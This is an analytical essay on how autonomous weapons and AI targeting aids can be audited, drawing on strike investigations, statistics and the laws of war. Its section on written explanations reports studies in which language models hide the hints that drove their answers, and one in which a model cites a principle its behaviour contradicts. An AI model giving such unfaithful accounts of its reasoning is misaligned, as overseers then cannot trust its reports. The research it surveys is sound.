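The timeline shows which labels the software assigned, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. One way to investigate this is to rerun the recorded data with something changed.

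Uber did a version of this when the investigators asked how its changes since the crash would have affected the outcome. It ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. But the new version contained many changes, so nobody can tell from the result which of them mattered, and the investigators were relying on the company's account of its own test.

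In a more informative test, an auditor keeps the software the same and changes one thing in the picture. Suppose a classifier labels a truck a missile launcher with a score of 0.96, and the threshold for attack is 0.90. The auditor replaces the trees behind the truck with bare ground, and the score falls to 0.95. The auditor then paints out the long tube on the truck's back, and the score falls to 0.40. The label evidently depended on the tube and hardly at all on the trees.

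Over many images, the auditor can measure the share of detections that a change takes below the threshold. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of software that detects animals for conservation monitoring, calls this share the flip rate. If removing the trees takes 30 of 200 detections below the threshold, the flip rate is 15 per cent, and the auditor has found a problem.

Military classifiers can depend on the background of an image. In MSTAR, a collection of radar images that researchers use to train software to recognise military vehicles, the backgrounds differ from one type of vehicle to another. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), neural networks can use these differences to identify the vehicle type more often than chance from patches of background alone. A network that relies on the background could log correct labels for years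 and then fail when the vehicles moved to different ground.

Tests that alter the input can also mislead. A grey patch over the tube may lower the score only because the classifier has never seen a truck with a grey patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines such tests on breast scans, warns that the results depend on how large the altered areas are and what replaces them. If the tube and a camouflage net would each produce the label alone, removing one at a time changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination of features quickly becomes laborious, since ten features have 1,023 combinations.

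Even so, these tests are the machine's clearest advantage over a soldier in verifying why it fired, because nobody can put a soldier back in the same moment with one detail changed. But the advantage comes from using software to identify targets and does not require autonomy. An auditor could run the same tests on a classifier that only advises a human operator, but could not rerun the operator's decision to follow its advice.

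### Heat maps

A heat map, a quicker kind of explanation, colours the parts of an image that seem to have contributed most to a label. One simple method calculates, for each pixel, how much the label's score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. If the colour is concentrated on the tube, an auditor will naturally conclude that the classifier recognised the tube.

Adebayo and colleagues tested that inference in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test they replaced a network's learned parameters with random numbers, and in another they trained a network on random labels. Either change should ruin a genuine explanation, but some methods produced maps that did not depend on the parameters or the labels. The simple pixel method and GradCAM passed both tests, while Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed.

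*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network that had learned from random labels and so could do no better than guess which digit it was shown. Many explanation methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero. This may be because some methods mostly pick out edges. Such a map will outline a zero, or a man holding a tube, whatever the network has learned.

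The problem also affects software that locates objects in a picture, which a drone's detector must do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the maps for one detector failed the test even when the researchers randomised all its parameters.

A heat map that passes these tests may still explain very little. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, though one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. An auditor can use a heat map to decide where to look, but can get much better evidence of whether that part of the image mattered by altering it and running the classifier again.

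### Explanations in words

Unlike image classifiers, language models can write down reasons for their outputs. A military force might add one to its attack-planning software so that every engagement came with a written justification. Many language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this text accurately describes what led to the answer.

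In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged such hints much more reliably than other models did.

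*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models that anyone can download would acknowledge a hint that had changed their answer. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of such cases and the best in 89.9 per cent, so even the best model failed to acknowledge it about one time in ten.

It also matters whether the force keeps the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither. A force that stored only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

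Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account is incomplete. They took some explanations that had failed the hint test, replaced each with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. It often did, so those explanations had contributed to the answer. When they let one model try 16 times, it mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90 per cent of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was metadata or a visual mark.

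An omission does not prove an explanation false, but an auditor still needs to know which factor tipped the decision and has only one engagement to examine. Asking the model again may not help, because language models can give different answers to the same question. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that is closer to what an auditor wants. They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. Their measure is the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes:

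(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the observer's errors, and the score is 25 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, with other language models as the observers. Their explanations were therefore informative, and they were more informative than explanations by outside models. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction.

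In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The swap showed that the model did not follow the principle it had cited, but an auditor with only the first record would have seen a respectable reason for the decision.

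Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, and their explanations may be better. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this. For now, a written justification is best treated like a soldier's statement, as a source of leads that an auditor has to check.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

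Wood argues that soldiers who use autonomous weapons mostly don't need explanations. Many weapons now in service, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, follow simple criteria, so there is little to explain. With more complex weapons, he thinks what matters is whether the person who deploys the weapon can predict what it will do.

Wood compares this person to the handler of a combat dog. From long training together, the handler knows when the dog will behave and when it may not, even without being able to read its mind. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's motives better and still be worse at predicting what it will do. Wood also worries that forces will treat explanations as a formality and deploy people who barely know the weapons they are given.

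Wood's example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down after the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter, killing 290 people. Wood thinks the cause was poor coordination among the crew, their equipment and other units, which no explanation of the ship's software would have addressed.

Wood's argument is persuasive about operators, particularly when a weapon is flying alone and nobody is there to read its explanation. But he makes an exception for people who investigate afterwards, because he accepts that knowing why a weapon made a mistake makes the fault quicker and easier to fix. If responsible use depends on prediction, as he argues, auditors should also ask for the test results and training records that show what the handler had reason to expect. Most of these will be outside the engagement record.

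*Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, argues that nobody can cross-examine an opaque targeting algorithm, and calls for mandatory disclosure of algorithms in reviews after strikes. The first claim is too strong, because an auditor can test an algorithm on thousands of altered inputs, which is a form of cross-examination. The article also says that even developers with full access to a model cannot reliably reconstruct what drove a particular classification. If so, disclosure is not enough, and auditors need a working copy of the software to experiment on.

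The label, the score and the threshold are enough for an auditor to check whether a drone obeyed its release rule. After a wrongful engagement, however, the force must also decide what to do with its other drones, hundreds of which may be running the same classifier. Unlike a soldier's misjudgement, which may be his alone, the classifier's fault is present in every copy. A commander who knows that poor light caused the error can keep the drones on the ground at dusk, but one who doesn't know the cause has to ground them all or accept that the error may happen again.

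## Checking records against what was on the ground

Someone has to find out that an engagement was wrongful before a commander can look for a fault in the classifier, and finding out takes evidence from outside the weapon. Air forces already face this problem with human crews, whose strikes they have filmed for decades. Investigators have sometimes visited the sites afterwards and compared the film with what they found.

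### What strike video has missed

The largest public comparison covers the American air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) drew on the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. Khan (2021) reports in *The Civilian Casualty Files* that the newspaper looked for patterns across these assessments, which military officials admitted they had not done, and visited more than 100 of the sites.

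The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the campaign. The New York Times sent reporters to a selection of places, including some where the military had accepted reports of civilian deaths and some where it had dismissed them. The reporters found hundreds of deaths missing from the count. The newspaper wrote that nobody can determine the full toll, but that it is far higher than the Pentagon has acknowledged.

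Several of the cases began when someone misread what was on the screen. In Ramadi in November 2015, US forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an ISIS fighting position, and struck the building. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes* reports that a military review later identified the object as a child, who died in the strike. In another case, a car mistaken for a car bomb was carrying a family of four fleeing the fighting, and the strike killed them and three other civilians. Near Tokhar in Syria in 2016, US forces reported killing 85 fighters, but they had bombed houses and killed more than 120 villagers.

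The cameras may have worked perfectly each time. A camera can record a man dragging something heavy, but people or a classifier must still decide what it is. A camera above a house doesn't record what is inside, so an accurate video of an empty yard can lead an analyst to report that no civilians were present when a dozen were indoors.

Sometimes the mistake comes before the video. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, by Lewis, collected lessons from such incidents for the US military's Joint Staff. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis described a 2010 case from Afghanistan. American special forces knew that enemy fighters were somewhere along a compass bearing. They searched along it with a drone, followed the nearest thing they found, three vehicles, and called in an air strike that killed dozens of civilians. The video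 would have confirmed that three vehicles were on that bearing, but it could not confirm that the fighters were in them.

The battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa in 2017 gives a rough idea of how much ground inquiries can add. The US military concluded that its air strikes and artillery had "more likely than not" killed 178 civilians. According to RAND's *Civilian Casualties*, groups such as Amnesty International and Airwars, whose workers were often on the ground in the city, attributed 744 civilian deaths to American strikes, about four times as many. Part of the gap probably comes from different standards of proof, since it can be hard to tell whose shell brought down a house, so not all 566 extra deaths should be treated as ones that video missed. The counts are also an imperfect guide to how many engagements were wrongful, because a strike on a lawful target can kill civilians.

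Military reviewers also missed deaths for reasons unrelated to cameras. They abandoned an inquiry into a report of 30 deaths in the Siha neighbourhood of Mosul because they could not find a place of that name, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Times team found it on Google Maps, spelled "Sihah". RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes an official who had to fly to another country to watch a strike recording after the military replaced the tool that stored its strike video. Commands kept their data in separate spreadsheets, and one officer knew that some was missing but couldn't tell how much. An autonomous weapon's records could be lost in the same way.

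### Counting tanks in Kosovo

Overcounts of destroyed military targets are a useful check because reluctance to admit civilian deaths cannot explain them. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, pilots attacked Yugoslav armour from high altitude and reported what they had hit, often with cockpit video. The Pentagon claimed that about 120 tanks had been destroyed. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched Kosovo by helicopter and on foot after the war had found 14 destroyed tanks, and evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had listed as confirmed.

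Yugoslav troops had built decoy tanks, and a bomb that hits a decoy produces a convincing video. But the army also had time to tow damaged vehicles away before the investigators arrived, so a missing wreck is weak evidence that a pilot missed. NATO's own assessment of September 1999 credited its pilots with hitting 93 tanks, and accepted other evidence of a hit where no wreck remained. The true number may be between that figure and the ground search's count.

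### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, US forces watched a car from the air for hours as it drove around the city. They believed the driver was preparing another attack and fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation (The Washington Times, 2021).

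In the summary of its inquiry, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), the Pentagon conceded that the car, its occupant and its contents posed no risk to American forces. It attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. According to The Dallas Express, Ahmadi had been driving colleagues to and from work, collecting his employer's laptop and loading containers of water into the boot. Someone who already suspected him could have seen all of this as preparation for a bombing.

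Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the inquiry, found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before the strike. He pointed out that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to absorb in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Analysts who reviewed the footage frame by frame a few hours after the attack had already concluded that it killed at least three children.

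The recording was valuable because it let people who were under no pressure notice what the strike team had missed, and it would have done so even if every witness had died. The public could see it only after The New York Times sued for its release. An autonomous weapon's recording would have allowed the same review.

But rewatching the footage could not have established who employed Ahmadi or what was in his containers. Water and liquid explosive look the same through plastic from several kilometres up. Reporters and investigators had to learn those facts from people who knew him and from evidence on the ground.

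An auditor can find a weapon's mistake in its sensor data only if the data would have looked different had the target been what the weapon took it for. The Kabul video showed signs of a child that a careful reviewer could find, but water looked the same as explosives, so the video supported the wrong account as well as the right one. More reviewers or a better classifier would not help in such a case, because they would all be limited to what the camera recorded. Additional reviewers may even do harm if a commander counts five people who watched the same video as five independent confirmations.

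Suppose the man on the roof had been carrying a real launcher instead of a pipe, because he had found it and was taking it to the police. The drone's sensor data would then be the same as in a correct engagement.

### The school in Minab

The discussion so far has concerned what a crew saw or thought it saw, but an American strike in February 2026 hit a school because of information in a database.

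On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the great majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

US officials and others familiar with the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which labelled the school building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

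A Tomahawk cruise missile attacks a location its operators chose in advance. A perfect record from the missile that hit the school would presumably have shown a normal flight and an impact at the coordinates in its orders. An auditor who compared the impact with the target file would have found that they matched, because both depended on the same wrong entry.

The Times noted that the United States had made this kind of mistake before. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

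The military had several chances to catch the error in Minab. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Targeting databases also contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to sources Cohen quotes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

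These failures suggest that the engagement record should also include every database entry that contributed to the attack, the date somebody last verified it, any warning attached to it, and the name of whoever overrode the warning. For Minab, a few lines of this information would have been more useful than the missile data. The information would come from the planning software, so a force could store it for a crewed bomber as easily as for an autonomous drone.

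**AI's role** is harder to establish. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes, to identify priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons for them. Maven drew on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) describes the strike as a case of Maven processing stale data.

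Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common human one. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. These sources expected that the compound was on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike.

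These accounts are partly compatible. The wrong entry seems to have come from people who failed to update a database, and software that ranks or displays such entries would have passed it on. The public still does not know whether Maven moved the school up the list or made a busy officer less likely to question it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 8 October 2026, according to a letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

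Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare old and new satellite images and search the web far faster than analysts can. Software does seem capable of this, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that there was evidence online to find. But this argument supports having software check targets before an attack, and it applies just as well when a human gives the order to fire.

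### Where independent evidence comes from

Outsiders worked out a good deal about Minab without any American records. Within four days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) had used commercial images to suggest that the school was hit in a precision strike on the neighbouring base, possibly because of old targeting information. Associated Press (2026) later reconstructed the morning from video, human rights reports and interviews with researchers and civilians inside and outside Iran. Each kind of source has different weaknesses:

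| Source | What it can establish | What can prevent its use |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Weapon fragments, the use of a building, objects the victims carried | Enemy control, mines, further attacks, people clearing the debris |
| Witnesses and relatives | Who the victims were and what they were doing | Flight, fear of an armed group, reasons to conceal a fighter's role |
| Hospital and burial records | Names, ages, injuries and dates | Closed hospitals, bodies under rubble, no entry for military status |
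| Satellite images | Damage, and changes in a site over years | Cloud, smoke, long gaps between images, too little detail to identify people |
| Phones, security cameras and other drones | The scene from another angle, before and after | Power cuts, internet shutdowns, missing times or places |

Satellite images may be enough to show that a building hit in a strike was a school. An attack by a small drone on one man is much harder to check. It may leave no damage that a satellite can detect, and by the time anyone arrives, a neighbour may have taken the pipe he was carrying. The people who know what it was are probably his family, whom the force may not believe, and other men on the roof, who may also be dead. A second drone that stays overhead can help, but its camera may be no better at distinguishing a pipe from a launcher.

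A military may decide against a visit even when one is possible. In PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Lewis said the US military's reasons for not doing more are that it lacks the resources and that the extra work would put its troops at risk. He suggested working more closely with outside organisations, because combining their information with the military's video gives better estimates than the video alone.

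The Pentagon has recently been losing the staff who would do this work. Its inspector general reported in May that the department had stopped funding its data platform for civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the people assigned to the subject (Department of War Inspector General, 2026). The October letter from Crow's office cited reports that Central Command's full-time civilian-harm staff had fallen from more than ten people to one.

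Evidence can also exist without anyone putting it together. After a strike, the US military normally does a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and the third draws on all available intelligence to work out what happened. For Minab, Cohen reports, analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and their findings pointed to American responsibility, but the third had not begun by early July. One official explained that a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

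Comparing two incomplete lists of wrongful engagements can sometimes show roughly how many are missing from both. Suppose a force's own review of a campaign finds 20, a ground inquiry finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The ground inquiry found 12 of the force's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 30 are also 60 per cent of all wrongful engagements, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 would be missing from both.

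This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If both are likely to include attacks on crowded streets and miss attacks on isolated farms, they will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. If the force investigates only the complaints that the ground inquiry sends it, there is no independent second list.

### Turning audits into an error rate

Checking an engagement properly is slow and expensive, so auditors will usually check a sample. Suppose a force's autonomous drones have carried out 1,000 engagements. Auditors establish what happened on the ground in 200 of them and find that 6 were wrongful.

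How well the 200 represent the other 800 depends on how the auditors chose them. If they chose at random, the best estimate of the error rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. A sample of 200 would have less than a one-in-forty chance of containing six or more wrongful engagements if the true rate were below 1.1 per cent, or six or fewer if it were above 6.4 per cent.

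If the auditors checked whichever sites they could reach, and nothing is known of the rest, the audit shows only that the rate lies somewhere between 0.6 per cent (6 in 1,000, if the other 800 were all correct) and 80.6 per cent (806 in 1,000, if they were all wrongful). Nobody would believe the upper figure, but the reasons for rejecting it would have to come from outside the audit. Sites near the front, which auditors can't reach, could quite plausibly have two or three times the error rate of the sites they can.

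Drawing the sample at random does not fully solve this, because some of the chosen sites will be out of reach. Suppose the auditors draw 200 sites, check only 150 and find 6 wrongful engagements among them. The share of wrongful engagements in the sample could be anywhere from 6 in 200 to 56 in 200, or 3 to 28 per cent. Replacing the 50 unchecked sites with ones that are easier to reach would bring the number of checks back to 200 but hide this uncertainty. A force that publishes an error rate should also publish how many of the engagements in its sample it failed to check.

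The draw has to include engagements that nobody has complained about and, ideally, every drone that the force lists as lost.

Checks can also miss errors, because an auditor working only from the drone's video cannot see what the camera missed. If such an auditor recognises one wrongful engagement in three, the 6 found imply about 18 in the sample of 200, or 9 per cent. Checking a larger sample the same way would narrow the interval around 3 per cent without moving it closer to 9. Checking 200 engagements on the ground may therefore be more useful than checking 1,000 on a screen.

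### When an audit finds no errors

A defender of autonomous weapons might report that auditors checked 200 random engagements and found none that was wrongful. The rate could still be well above zero. If each engagement has a probability *p* of being wrongful, the chance of finding none in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit of the usual 95 per cent range is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

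(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 checks without an error, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 15 wrongful attacks in every 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a force would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

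### How many checks a comparison needs

The claim that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers requires two error rates, and the difference between them may be small. Suppose that the true rates are 1 per cent for one side and 2 per cent for the other. That is an important difference, since the worse side makes twice as many wrongful attacks. A standard formula gives the number of engagements that auditors must check on each side:

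*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by luck. The formula gives about 2,300 ground inquiries on each side, or 4,600 in all. For comparison, The New York Times visited a little over 100 sites in its study.

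With only 200 checks on each side, the auditors would expect to find 2 wrongful engagements on the better side and 4 on the worse. By chance, they would find fewer on the worse side about one time in seven, and equal numbers about one time in eight.

The machine's engagements would be easier to verify if their records made each check less work. A precise time and position would spare investigators the search for Siha, and a clear image of the target would help them decide what to ask about. But they would still need to check about 2,300 engagements by soldiers, whose error rates are even less well known.

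The two groups also have to be comparable. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia increased when the military introduced early AI into its targeting, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced harm. This counts against confident claims that AI has already made strikes more accurate. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the places they hit may also have changed. The AI, Maven, was assisting people, so the finding does not measure the error rate of a weapon that selects its own targets.

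### Shared errors and new software

These calculations treat engagements as independent, but drones that run the same classifier do not fail independently. Suppose a fleet carries out 50 engagements a day for 20 days. One evening, low sun makes the classifier mistake tools for launchers, and the fleet makes 30 wrongful attacks. It makes none on the other 19 days. The rate of wrongful attacks over the 1,000 engagements is 3 per cent, and a random sample of them will give an unbiased estimate of that rate.

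The 3 per cent error rate is nearly useless as a forecast. If each day has a 1 in 20 chance of such an evening, there is about a 36 per cent chance that the next 20 days will include none and the fleet will make no errors. There is about a 26 per cent chance of two or more, and so of at least 60 wrongful attacks. If the errors were independent, 1,000 engagements without an error would be practically impossible at a rate of 3 per cent. The forecast's reliability depends on how many different conditions the auditors have covered, and 1,000 engagements over 20 days in one valley cover very few.

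Soldiers also share errors. A whole company can receive the same bad intelligence, and the Minab database entry would have misled any pilot given it. But soldiers' judgements vary more than those of identical classifiers, so a fleet's errors are likely to come in larger batches.

Software updates can also make a pooled error rate misleading, because versions may differ. Suppose that half of the 200 checked engagements used classifier 17 and half used classifier 18, and that all 6 wrongful ones came from classifier 17. The pooled rate is 3 per cent, but classifier 17 was wrong in 6 per cent of its checked engagements and classifier 18 in none. By the rule of three, classifier 18's true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and only new checks can lower that limit.

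An auditor could save some of this work by running both versions on stored images from earlier engagements whose ground truth is known. It would be encouraging if classifier 18 correctly labelled all 6 cases that classifier 17 got wrong. But the engineers may have used those images to correct the fault, in which case a good result would be weak evidence of how the classifier handles new ones. The stored images also come mostly from occasions when the old version decided to attack, so they would not reveal people whom only the new version would attack.

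A force that checks 200 engagements a month would need almost a year to reach 2,300 for a single version of the classifier. It could not update the classifier during that time, and few commanders would agree to keep flying software with a known fault so that auditors could finish measuring it.

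## What a record proves in law

If an auditor establishes that the man on the roof was carrying a pipe, the engagement was wrongful but not necessarily unlawful. Courts judge an attacker on the information available at the time of the decision. A record of what someone saw can therefore matter in court even if it cannot show what was there.

### The information available at the time

In the autumn of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was withdrawing his army from Finland into Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue it by land and perhaps to come ashore behind it, but extreme cold and short days made it almost impossible to check their movements from the air. His troops removed most people from the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports. The Soviet pursuit was weaker than he had expected.

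An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic for wanton destruction, among other charges. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the judgment. The judges accepted that the evidence, viewed in retrospect, could well show the destruction was unnecessary. But they held that they had to assess the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They acquitted him of this charge because he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was urgently necessary. They cited gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark as evidence that the army had expected an attack.

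*Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes the result as a rule against second-guessing commanders who had to decide in difficult conditions with little information. The United States applied the same principle to autonomous weapons in 2017. It said investigators assessing whether a commander's decision to use one was reasonable would need to consider whether the commander acted in good faith on the information available. An honest commander who overlooked a clear warning could still have acted unreasonably.

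This principle makes sensor records more useful to a court than to an auditor trying to establish what actually happened. Suppose a soldier had shot the man on the roof, and the soldier's helmet camera had filmed a long tube on the man's shoulder. The video could not show whether the tube was a launcher, but it would show roughly what the soldier could see, which is what a court needs to know. Video can also count against an attacker. The Kabul footage contained signs of a child two minutes before the strike, so a court could ask whether the crew should have noticed them.

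The autonomous drone's video is less direct evidence. Jamming had cut the link, so the commander never saw the video, and it could not show what the commander knew when launching the drone. Under the standard, recordings are therefore most valuable when a person was watching the target and decided to fire.

### The commander's record

A long-range drone might attack hours after its launch. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that people who deploy autonomous weapons may not know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of an attack. They found that states broadly agree that users need some knowledge of how the weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States disagree about how much knowledge the law requires and how far in advance users can make the necessary judgements.

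The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) sets out what a commander must judge when the specific targets are unknown. The commander must intend to attack military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough at selecting them. The commander must also judge that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive, and take further feasible precautions. An investigator would need evidence of each of these judgements, and most of it would have to come from people. For the drone over the village, the commander's record should include:

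- the intelligence on who was in the village, with its date and source
- the test results the commander had seen, including any objects the classifier was known to confuse
- the limits on area and flight time and the 0.90 threshold, with the reasons for each
- what the drone was to do if it lost its link
- the civilian harm and the military advantage that the commander expected from the whole flight
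- the alternatives, such as waiting or sending a crewed weapon, and why the commander rejected them.

The drone's own record would contain some of the limits, but not the reasons for them. The instruction about the lost link is especially important because the law requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, and nobody could have cancelled this attack once the link had failed. A commander who expected jamming should have had to decide beforehand whether the drone could keep attacking without supervision.

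In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes linking each stage of a system's life, from training data to after-action review, to named people or teams, and storing those links in its logs. Investigators would then at least know whom to question.

A force could demand the same record from an officer who orders an artillery strike. The need is greater with an autonomous weapon because the commander makes one judgement for the whole flight and no one else looks at the target before the weapon fires. A record written before the launch can still be self-serving, but it is better evidence than a statement made after the death because the commander doesn't yet know which mistake will need an excuse.

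### One log, two legal outcomes

The pipe example shows how much depends on the commander's record. Suppose the man is a civilian repairing his roof and nobody else is outdoors. In two situations, the drone takes the same pictures, logs the same score of 0.94 and fires at the same moment. In both, the commander has read in a test report that the detector flags 95 per cent of people with launchers and 2 per cent of everyone else.

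| What the commander knew | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the village | 20 fighters with launchers and about a dozen civilians, after an evacuation | 5 fighters with launchers and about 500 civilians, sheltering indoors |
| Urgency | The fighters were about to fire on a convoy | None; a crewed drone could have checked the village first |
| Warnings | None | Troops had reported that the classifier mistook pipes for launchers |

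If everyone in the village came into view in the first situation, the commander could expect the drone to flag 19 of the 20 fighters and an average of about 0.25 civilians. In the second, the drone would flag about 5 fighters and 10 civilians, so about two-thirds of its targets would be people without launchers.

Two examples from the United States suggest how it would judge reliance on an automated assessment. Relying on the assessment seems reasonable if the system has a very low rate of false alarms, other intelligence supports the assessment and combat is under way. Striking immediately does not seem reasonable if the false-alarm rate is significant, there is no hurry and the context contradicts the assessment. Both examples concern a person who sees the assessment before deciding whether to fire. The same considerations should apply at least as strictly to a commander who delegates the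 decision in advance, since that commander will have no later chance to seek more information.

On this approach, the first launch was probably lawful and the second probably was not. The man was a civilian both times and the drone's log is identical, so an investigator with only the log could not tell the two launches apart.

The law forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, but Bruun and colleagues report that experts disagree about what "specific" means for autonomous weapons. Some think it can cover a class of targets, while others think it must mean one particular target. If the second view is right, the commander broke the law in both situations by sending the drone after anyone with a launcher, and the release rule in the drone's record would be strong evidence against the commander.

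### Weighing harm against advantage

Even if the man had been carrying a real launcher, the attack might have been disproportionate. Suppose a family of five was in the room below him, out of view of the drone's camera. The drone's log might not include the intelligence about the house, which the commander would have used to estimate civilian harm. It might also omit what the launcher threatened, such as a convoy due on the road that afternoon, and the value of the attack would have depended on that threat.

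Software such as Arkin's ethical governor could log the harm it predicted and the limit it applied, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths were acceptable. Khachatryan argues that proportionality requires an understandable record of the information the system used, the options considered or rejected, and how the balance was struck. If a weapon works from limits set before launch, much of that record would have to come from the people who set them.

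### Deaths for which nobody is liable

The United States also holds that mere accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians. If a fin jams and a missile hits the wrong house, a complete engagement record might explain the deaths and clear everyone involved. Relatives would benefit from learning what happened, but they might have nobody to hold responsible.

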